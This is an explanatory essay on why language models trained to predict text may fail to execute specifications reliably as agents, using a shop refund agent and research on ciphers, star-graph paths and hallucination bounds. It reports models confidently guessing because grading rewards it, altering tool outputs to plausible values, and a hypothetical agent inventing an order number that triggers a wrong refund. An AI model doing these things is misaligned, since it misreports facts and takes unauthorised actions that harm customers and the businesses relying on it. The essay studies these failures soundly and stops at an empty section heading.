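# Predicting plausible text and executing a specification: what the difference means for the reliability of language-model agents

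## Predicting text and executing a specification

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it so that those probabilities match what people wrote as closely as possible. A conventional computer program instead specifies what must happen for every input it covers, and a machine that does something else with one of those inputs has malfunctioned.

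Companies now give language models work that programs, or people following a rulebook, used to do. For example, a shop might connect a customer-service agent built on a language model to its payment system and instruct it to refund only unopened items returned within 30 days. That instruction resembles a program, but the model was first trained to predict text, and researchers disagree about how much that origin still matters when the model issues refunds.

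### Prediction and its loss

The pieces of text are called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are usually written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given".

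Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text by sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Software divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time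 for the same model and text, but the prose tends to be generic and repetitive.

Training uses the same probabilities, but the next token is already known from the corpus. The penalty at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the writer continued with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the writer continued with "that", it is about 2.5 nats. A probability of 1 for the right token gives a loss of zero. The training software averages these losses over a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, so a bad guess never becomes part of the input for later predictions.

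### Why the loss rewards matching the frequencies

One might expect that a model under this penalty should learn to put everything on the likeliest token. It should not, and the refund desk shows why. Suppose that the training text contains many chats in which a shop has a 30-day policy and a customer asks for a refund too late. The clerk refuses in 98% of them and grants the refund in 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the decision as a single token, and suppose that nothing else in the chats helps to tell the two outcomes apart. A model that gives the late refund a probability of q then has an average loss at that token of

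−0.98 ln(1 − q) − 0.02 ln q.

| Probability given to the late refund | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.139 |
| 1% | 0.102 |
| 2% | 0.098 |
| 5% | 0.110 |
| 10% | 0.149 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 2% (setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.02). A model that was certain of refusal would have slightly lower loss on the 98 ordinary chats but infinite loss on the other two.

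The same holds for any number of possible continuations. Write p for the distribution of the data and q for the model's. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard decomposition:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The left side is the expected loss. H(p), the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible predictor reproduces the frequencies in its data, including those of rare events. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric because a low loss requires the model to cover what the reference text contains.

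Real models fall short of this optimum. Kalai and colleagues point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training data, but they argue that ordinary training should get one aspect of it roughly right. If the total probability a model gives to all outputs above some probability threshold differs from those outputs' total share of the data, then scaling the model's probabilities on that set up or down would lower the loss. The two totals should therefore agree in a model that has reached a minimum of the loss and is flexible enough to make that adjustment. Tests of models fresh from pretraining support this fairly well. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often its answers were right.

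### What a specification fixes

Programming-language researchers have a way of writing down exactly what a program does, called operational semantics. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, give a miniature example, a language with nothing in it but assignment and the addition of whole numbers. One rule covers addition: where both sides of "+" are plain numbers, replace the expression with their sum. Another covers the case where the left side is still an expression, and the instruction there is to take one step on the left side first. A rule for assignment stores the value under its name once the right side has come down to a single number. The stored names and values together make up the program's state. Running one line goes like this:

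```
x = 2 + 3 + 4     state: empty
x = 5 + 4         state: empty
x = 9             state: empty
(nothing left)    state: x is 9
```

An interpreter is a program that does this. It finds the rule that applies, applies it, and repeats until nothing remains, without estimating anything. If the addition rule is changed so that "+" means subtraction, the interpreter ends with x at −5, regardless of how many programs it has run under the old rule or what people usually mean by a plus sign. Thimmaiah and colleagues built their tests of language models around redefinitions like this and used conventional interpreters to produce the answer key.

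A specification can also describe only the result and leave out the steps. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (C. A. R. Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when it finishes. For the refund desk, P could be that the system holds a whole number of days and a yes or no for "opened". R could be that the decision is "refund" exactly when the item is unopened and the number of days is at most 30. Any program that satisfies this specification is correct, whatever steps it uses.

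Both kinds of statement are formal specifications. They use a language with an exact meaning, and they determine whether a behaviour is correct in every case they cover. Hoare noted that the notation does not guarantee that a program will finish, and that a proof about a program holds on a real machine only if the machine satisfies the axioms the proof assumed. So the guarantee is conditional too, but on assumptions that an engineer can write down and check.

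### The refund rule, written twice

As code, the shop's policy takes three lines:

```
def decide(days_since_purchase, opened):
    if days_since_purchase <= 30 and not opened: return "refund"
    return "refuse"
```

A customer writes in on day 34 about an unopened kettle and explains that a hospital stay caused the delay. The interpreter compares 34 with 30 and returns "refuse". The hospital stay cannot affect the outcome, because it is not an input. (The code also had to settle something that the English sentence leaves open, namely that the 30 days run from purchase and not from delivery.)

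Suppose the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers, contains the rule "Refund only unopened items returned within 30 days," followed by the customer's message. For a pure predictor of text, both are context. The rule shifts the probabilities, usually by a lot, because clerks with a written policy mostly follow it. The hospital stay also shifts them, and a polite tone might too. If clerks in the training text grant late refunds in 2% of similar cases, even when the policy is visible, then an ideal predictor of that text also grants them in 2%. Over 10,000 late requests, sampling would produce about 200 refunds that the policy forbids.

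Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to do what most clerks did in the same situation, so it reduces forbidden refunds only where most clerks followed the rule. At a temperature of 0.5, the 2% falls to about 0.04%, or four refunds in 10,000, and with greedy decoding it falls to zero. But if 60% of clerks broke the rule and granted a refund when a customer mentioned a hospital, a model using greedy decoding would grant every such request.

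A model can also grant a forbidden refund when no clerk in its training text ever did. Suppose the model fits the text imperfectly and gives a late refund a probability of 1%, so that the shop wrongly grants one in every hundred late requests. The error adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the training loss at that token. If the corpus has 156 billion tokens, the size of one well-known collection of web text, and 10,000 of them are decisions like this one, the error adds about 100 nats to the total loss, which is less than a billionth of a nat per token. Training still pushes against the mistake whenever one of these decisions comes up, but the push weakens as the remaining probability shrinks, and the average loss that developers watch barely changes.

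Clean training text does not guarantee a close fit either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model will produce some errors even when its corpus is error-free, if the facts follow no learnable pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A 30-day limit is much easier to learn than a list of birthdays, so that figure does not apply to the refund desk. But they also note that base models can replicate errors in their training text, and this does apply there.

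Engineers correct a system that doesn't match its specification, but if a descriptive model doesn't match what it describes, they correct the model. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws on Raymond Turner, for whom "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". In pretraining, a language model is a descriptive model. A clerk's late refund is a fact for it to predict, and the model is wrong if it rules out such refunds. Under the shop's policy, each of the 200 late refunds is an error, regardless of the 9,800 correct refusals. Turner concedes that always correcting the system is an idealisation, since people do revise specifications that turn out to misstate what they wanted.

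Prediction and execution can still produce the same output. If a body of text contained only accurate records of an interpreter's steps, an ideal predictor of that text would always give the correct next step a probability of 1, and its output would be indistinguishable from the interpreter's. In practice, the gap depends on how often people depart from the rule in comparable text and how closely the model fits the cases where they follow it.

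### From predictor to agent

Developers don't deploy a refund agent straight from pretraining. A base model often continues the text of an instruction instead of following it. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) gives the example of asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to "Write an article about American football". Instead of writing the article, the model might add a valid continuation of the sentence, such as "and its influence on television in America."

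Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, deals with this. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. The first, instruction tuning, continues with the same cross-entropy loss on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. For FLAN, an early example, Dalvi puts the size at about 250 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion for pretraining. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training is usually reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The training target has changed, because the reward depends on the whole answer rather than on each token's resemblance to some text.

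More recently, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. According to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on post-training, this work has concentrated on mathematics, code and science. The steps can matter a good deal. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. This is at least somewhat like how an interpreter works, one small step at a time with the intermediate results written out.

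To make an agent, engineers put the model in a loop with other software. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for the company's coding agent. The model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format requesting some operation. For a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the operation, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. The model itself never executes anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it as emitting "a structured request", which the customer's code or Anthropic's servers then run.

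Erik Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, compares the model's part in this to a branch predictor, the circuit in a processor that guesses which instruction will come next. Meijer notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a branch predictor guesses at a program that already exists, whereas a language model makes up the program one instruction at a time. A processor also checks its guess against the real program and discards it if it was wrong, but the language model has no real program to check against. The model can also alter the results that tools return. In Meijer's example, a weather tool reports 10,000°F in Palo Alto, and the model tells the user 100°F, a more plausible number.

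The loop turns a wrong continuation into an action. In a chat window, "Of course, I'll refund that for you" is a sentence, and a person can notice the mistake before anyone acts on it. In the refund agent, the corresponding tokens might be `refund(order=5121, amount=39.90)`. The payment software executes that line exactly, as it would any other valid call, and sends the money. It has no access to the 2% probability the model gave the call. The confirmation is then added to the prompt, so the model's next output is conditioned on a conversation in which the shop has granted a late refund. This does not happen in pretraining, where the next step always continues from the real text.

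### Four views and four questions

People disagree about how much the shop should worry. Some think prediction training has lasting effects, so even a heavily post-trained agent will lean towards what is usual in text when a rule requires something unusual. Others think later training overcomes the first objective, because rewarding correct results discourages habits that produce wrong ones. Some would check the instructions before blaming the model, since the sentence about 30 days does not cover a kettle that arrived broken, and neither a person nor a machine can follow a rule that nobody wrote. Many engineers would prefer not to depend on the answer. They would keep the specification outside the model and have the payment software check the 30-day limit, so that a forbidden call fails.

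These views differ on four questions that experiments can help answer. Does a model follow the rule it is given, or its prior, meaning what training led it to expect before it considers that rule? Why do agents break rules that they can state correctly when asked? Do small errors add up over a long task? Does reliability rise with capability, or can a model become much more capable with little gain in reliability?

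## The case that prediction training leaves lasting marks

Researchers who hold this view accept that language models can follow rules. But because a model first learned to predict text, they expect it to make more mistakes where a rule calls for unusual output than where it calls for ordinary output, even if a program would handle both equally well. For example, they would expect a refund agent to misapply a 29-day limit more often than a 30-day one, because people write "30 days" more often.

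### From the training task to the errors

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues used a method from biology and cognitive science. They identified the problem a system developed to solve, then looked for failures when people use it for something else. For example, the human spine evolved for life on four legs, and walking on two can cause back pain. Language models developed by predicting the next word of internet text, which is called autoregression, and people now ask them to count, sort and decode messages.

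The team concentrated on tasks with exactly one right answer, where it should make no difference how likely a piece of text is. They predicted that it would make a difference in three ways:

- A model does worse on a rare task than on a common task of the same complexity.
- It does worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.
- It sometimes does worse when the input is an unlikely piece of text, but this effect is weaker.

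The reasoning behind these predictions uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior, meaning how likely the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. The factor before it, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output accounts for the input.

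Rot-13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one plain text can produce a given coded message, so every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out however high its prior is. But neural networks rarely arrive at probabilities of exactly zero. In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", a difference of one letter. A model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher might give the letters "punagrq" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed". Suppose the rest of the sentence makes "changed" 100 times as probable as "chanted" before the model considers the coded letters. Multiplying each likelihood by its relative prior gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", so the model gives "changed" a probability of about 85%, although it has the cipher nearly right.

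When McCoy and colleagues planted one unlikely word in an otherwise ordinary sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary version more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, turned names that "were chanted for security reasons" into names that "were changed". McCoy and colleagues expect a model's errors to look like those of a system that computes a prior and a likelihood, but they don't suppose that the model actually does so.

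In the same scheme, a model that has seen few examples of a task has noisy likelihoods, so the prior counts for more. If the likelihoods carry almost no information, the output should be close to a pure sample of familiar text. GPT-4 received a message about a university professor who won awards in journalism and literature, written in rot-10, a rarely used cipher. It answered "To be or not to be, that is the question".

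The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of five models on 11 tasks. The likely sentences came from a news service. To make less likely ones, the team swapped in words that were grammatical but improbable, and to make very unlikely ones they shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Most conditions had 100 examples. GPT-4's results included these:

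| Task | More familiar condition | Less familiar condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Put misplaced articles ("a", "the") back | 83% (likely answer) | 2% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (commonest variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

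Changing one number in a program that decodes rot-13 makes it decode rot-12, but rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the shifts 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, and less than 3% for any other shift. Similarly, the models were often unusually accurate at counting when the answer was a multiple of ten. In one example GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, which is the closest result in these tests to the case of the shop with the 29-day limit.

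Some results didn't fit the pattern. The likelihood of the input had little or no effect on most tasks, as McCoy and colleagues had largely expected. The clear exception was recalling birthdays, where a model can't work out the answer from the name. Claude 3 did well on some rare ciphers, which suggests it had learned something closer to the general method. Gemini 1.0 decoded none of the messages, so it provided no evidence about ciphers.

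McCoy and colleagues also limited their claims. They asked most of the questions without prompting the model to reason in steps, because they wanted to compare conditions rather than find the best possible score. When they asked GPT-4 to decode step by step, accuracy rose substantially but the same differences remained. They noted that other training objectives might produce the same effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely the text is, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. They left the effects of instruction tuning for later work. They focused on next-word prediction because it makes up most of a model's training, and they conjectured that it therefore shapes the model more than other training does. That conjecture was reasonable in 2023, but the experiments did not test it.

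### Reasoning models and rare languages

OpenAI's o1 was a better test, because the company had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave the September 2024 preview of o1 some of the same tasks. It beat the earlier models on many of them, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

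OpenAI kept o1's reasoning private but disclosed how many tokens it used, which gave the team a second measure of difficulty besides accuracy. On all four tasks where they varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Token use could differ even when accuracy was nearly the same. When o1 built acronyms from the second letters of words, which people rarely do, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

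On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on common and rare tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. With less likely sentences, it also decoded rot-13 more accurately than the rarer rot-12. Reasoning training had therefore greatly reduced the effect of rarity, but some of it remained on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the remaining effect might arise because the model favours likely text as it writes out its reasoning, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

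At the end of 2024, a separate experiment tested GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, had it decode texts in which each letter had been shifted three places along the alphabet. It decoded all 25 texts made of real words but only seven of 25 made of nonsense words, although the decoding rule was the same. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. That would be a different mechanism from a pull towards likely answers, and their data can't distinguish between the two. GPT-4o did no better on nonsense words with a shift of three than with a shift of six, which is a less common cipher. It decoded ten of 25 with a shift of six, though with so few texts the difference could be chance.

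Another of their results shows that GPT-4o can fail to apply a rule it has just written out correctly. In one version of the test, it had to write out the full table of letter substitutions before giving its answer, and the tables were correct. Its answers for real words were exactly right 80% of the time with a shift of three, averaged over encoding and decoding, but 2% of the time with a shift of nine, where more than half the characters were wrong.

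All of these models are old, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the cipher tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures for GPT-4 and o1 may not hold for current models. The closest newer substitute is *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which has 80 short problems to solve in each of five deliberately eccentric programming languages. These languages have between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, and developers have little commercial reason to add them to post-training, so the benchmark tests how models perform when examples are scarce at every stage of training.

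Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six coding agents, which could run and fix their programs before submitting them. One of the languages was Brainfuck, whose programs are strings of single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells. When the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. When they could choose how to write it, both often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck, and Opus solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79. In one case, Opus submitted a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program that it had written directly, and the program failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed.

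This is roughly what the view predicts. The problems are easy (earlier models scored close to the maximum on them in Python), and the agents did far better when most of what they wrote was ordinary Python. It also fits a remedy that McCoy and colleagues had proposed, handing exact work to software that makes no probabilistic judgments. But Brainfuck is a much weaker test than rot-12, which is rare but no harder than rot-13. Brainfuck is both rare and hard to write, because the programmer has to remember what every memory cell holds. Rarity alone also did not stop the strongest agent, GPT-5.4, from solving all 80 problems in three of the other rare languages.

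### When correct text hides the rule

McCoy and colleagues attribute errors to a shortage of examples, but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a failure that more examples would not fix. They argue that a model may not learn to predict the next token well because of teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct preceding text during training. The better-known criticism, that small errors multiply as a model continues from its own output, assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well.

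Their demonstration is a puzzle about a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point and the goal, and it has to write out the path between them. Here is a small example with three branches:

```
links:   3→61  7→19  45→30  7→88  12→45  54→26  88→3  7→12  19→54
start:   7     goal: 61
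answer:  7  88  3  61
```

The easy way to solve this is to work backwards from 61. The only link to 61 comes from 3, and the only link to 3 comes from 88, which connects to the start. A few lines of code can do this for a graph of any size.

During training, however, the model predicts each number with the correct earlier numbers in its input. When it predicts the 3, the input already includes 88, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 88 and copy the other end. The same step then gives 61. Neither prediction requires using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from its trainer. Because the shortcut is simple, the model learns it quickly, and after that it learns nothing more from predicting those numbers.

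The shortcut doesn't work for the 88, because the starting point has three outgoing links. The model has to trace the path back from the goal, and it gets no credit for getting part of the way. If it gets one step wrong, it ends up somewhere arbitrary, and its choice of branch is no better than a guess. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to find the right procedure from this one number grows exponentially with path length. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, for instance, there are 100,000 possible procedures, and a nearly right one gets no more credit than a completely wrong one.

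Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on small models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, using 200,000 training graphs. The models learned to reproduce every training answer. On new graphs of the same size and shape, they found the right path about as often as they would have by picking a branch at random, which is 50% of the time with two branches and 10% with ten. To check that the shortcut was responsible, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step. In almost every setting, the models followed that branch to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

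Two changes to the training support the researchers' explanation. In the first, they replaced the correct answer in the model's input with copies of a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of links alone. This multi-token training made the shortcut impossible. On most graphs, it also made the task so hard that the models couldn't learn even the training examples. On some of the easier graphs, the models learned to solve new examples too. In one case that the researchers tracked in detail, the models learned the end of the path before the beginning, as one would expect if they were working backwards. The second change was to write the answers in reverse order, from the goal to the start. Each number then follows from the one before it, and even models with no pretraining learned the task.

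The damage therefore depends on the order in which the text presents things. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect trouble wherever a writer had to decide a later part of the text before writing an earlier one. Their example, offered as a conjecture, is a novel whose author planned the backstory before the opening conflict. Refund chats could have the same structure, because a clerk who opens with "Unfortunately" has already counted the days. Once that word is in the input, a model can easily predict the rest of the refusal without using the policy, so only predicting the opening word requires it. This would be a mild case, since comparing a number of days with 30 is much simpler than tracing a path. If the clerk first writes "that's 34 days since purchase", most of the difficulty goes away.

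The same point limits what the experiment can show about current agents. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is compatible with proofs that models can learn many-step problems when the training text includes the intermediate steps. The star graph is hard because the answer has to begin with a choice, and the text before it doesn't give the reasons for that choice. A reasoning model can write out the backward path before it answers. The puzzle is also artificial, and the researchers chose it because it shows the failure clearly. The experiment proves that a model can fit its training text perfectly and still miss a simple rule that produced the text, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with the text developers use.

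### A lower limit on false output

In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make some errors even after training on error-free text. The proof rests on the idea that producing a valid response is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

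To make this precise, sort all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test the classifier on a mixture, half of it valid text from the training distribution and half of it errors picked at random. The bound is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

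Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The two corrections, |V|/|E| and δ, are usually small. |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those responses make up.

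Both kinds of classifier mistake imply that the model produces false output. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's weight in the test. If the classifier rejects valid text, the model gives that text a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model must place as much total probability below the threshold as the training data does, but it can give each valid response there no more than 1/|E|. When there are few valid responses, most of that probability must go to errors.

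For example, suppose someone's birthday is not in the model's training data, and people in the training distribution always answer the question with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. Because the model has no information about the birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything. It correctly rejects every wrong date but also rejects all the valid text, so err_iiv is one half. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

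For a whole collection of such facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the classifier's error with something easier to count, the share s of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. For birthdays, with N training examples, the bound becomes

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. This is the source of their rule of thumb about birthdays that appear only once. The correction for sample size matters more than that rule suggests. If s is a fifth and the model is perfectly calibrated, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and it takes 100 million to bring it up to 18%. But the bound can't be far off for large collections, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method makes scarcely more errors than s.

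Kalai and colleagues stress that their proof applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not just to methods that predict one word at a time. They regard the comparison with autocomplete as no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. On their account, the errors come from trying to match what people write when the data doesn't determine the facts.

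### Why later training may not remove the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, where an incorrect fix to a program scores the same as a statement that the model couldn't find a fix.

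On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. When the instructions told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini ranked slightly higher.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a level of confidence t and make the penalty t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

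p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. "I don't know" scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only above that level of confidence. For a model that is 60% sure, it works out like this:

| Confidence level t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
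| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the confidence level stated in the instruction rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced false answers but cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would lower its place on a leaderboard. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score.

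These results show that strong models guessed too readily even after later training, but they don't show why. The habit may have survived from pretraining, or right-or-wrong grading may have taught it anew. Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the grading and describe hallucination as a product of incentives rather than an inherent defect of language models, so their account only partly supports the view that the original objective is the problem.

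### An invented order number

A refund agent can have the same problem with a tool call. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle but doesn't give the order number. The call has to look something like `refund(order=5121, amount=39.90)`. A model can learn this format from examples because it follows a regular pattern, but the order number is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and a recent one won't be in the training data at all. If the model learned from records of clerks who had the number on their screens, every call in those records contains a number, but the text doesn't show where the clerk found it. A pure predictor of such records would therefore fill in four plausible digits.

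The invented number might belong to someone else's order. If the shop has used half of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, about half of invented numbers will match another customer's order. Payment software that only checks whether the order exists will then send the money.

The agent can instead ask the customer or search the shop's records, both of which count as abstention in Kalai and colleagues' sense. Right-or-wrong grading does little harm here as long as the agent can continue after asking, because a guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a question usually gets the number. But the incentive to guess returns when the search is inconclusive. Suppose it finds two kettles under the same name, and the customer has stopped replying. If a test gives a point for refunding the right order and nothing otherwise, picking one at random has an expected score of 0.5, and leaving the case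 open scores zero. If refunding the wrong order loses nine points, picking one has an expected score of −4. Kalai and colleagues argue that search in general reduces hallucinations, but that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

The theorem doesn't imply that an agent has to guess. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a model that always answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the training distribution. Its δ is therefore 1, which makes the lower bound on its errors negative, consistent with its making none. Such a model predicts the text very poorly, but post-training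 doesn't have to preserve good prediction. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely after reinforcement learning than before it.

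## The case that later training overcomes the first objective

On the opposing view, a model acquires most of its skills from prediction training, and later training determines how it uses them. Its proponents would expect a refund agent to apply a 29-day limit as reliably as a 30-day one, provided developers had rewarded it often enough for getting such decisions right. This requires that predicting text can teach a model to work answers out, and that rewards make it do so even where typical text would lead it to a different answer.

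### Prediction can require computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what follows, which is far harder. News stories are similar, since a reporter writes down what happened but a predictor would have to foresee it. Yudkowsky claims only that the training loss would keep falling if models could factor large numbers, not that they can.

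Suppose a customer in a refund chat bought a kettle on 3 March, the date is now 6 April, and the clerk's next words are "that's 34 days". A model that can subtract dates has a loss near zero at the number, while one that can't, and treats every number from 1 to 60 as equally likely, has a loss of ln 60, or about 4.1 nats. Next-token training therefore pushes a model towards learning arithmetic wherever people have written down the results.

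Yudkowsky also distinguishes predicting human error from being prone to it. An actor can play a careless character well without being careless. A model that assigns a 2% probability to a late refund may have correctly inferred that the policy forbids such refunds and also learned that clerks sometimes grant them anyway. Later training would then only have to make the model act on the policy rather than imitate the clerks.

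Commenters on the post objected to its stronger statement that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", because the statement compares perfect prediction with ordinary human ability. The lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular network will achieve. This objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that prediction can reward skills beyond those of human writers.

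### Computing with and without written steps

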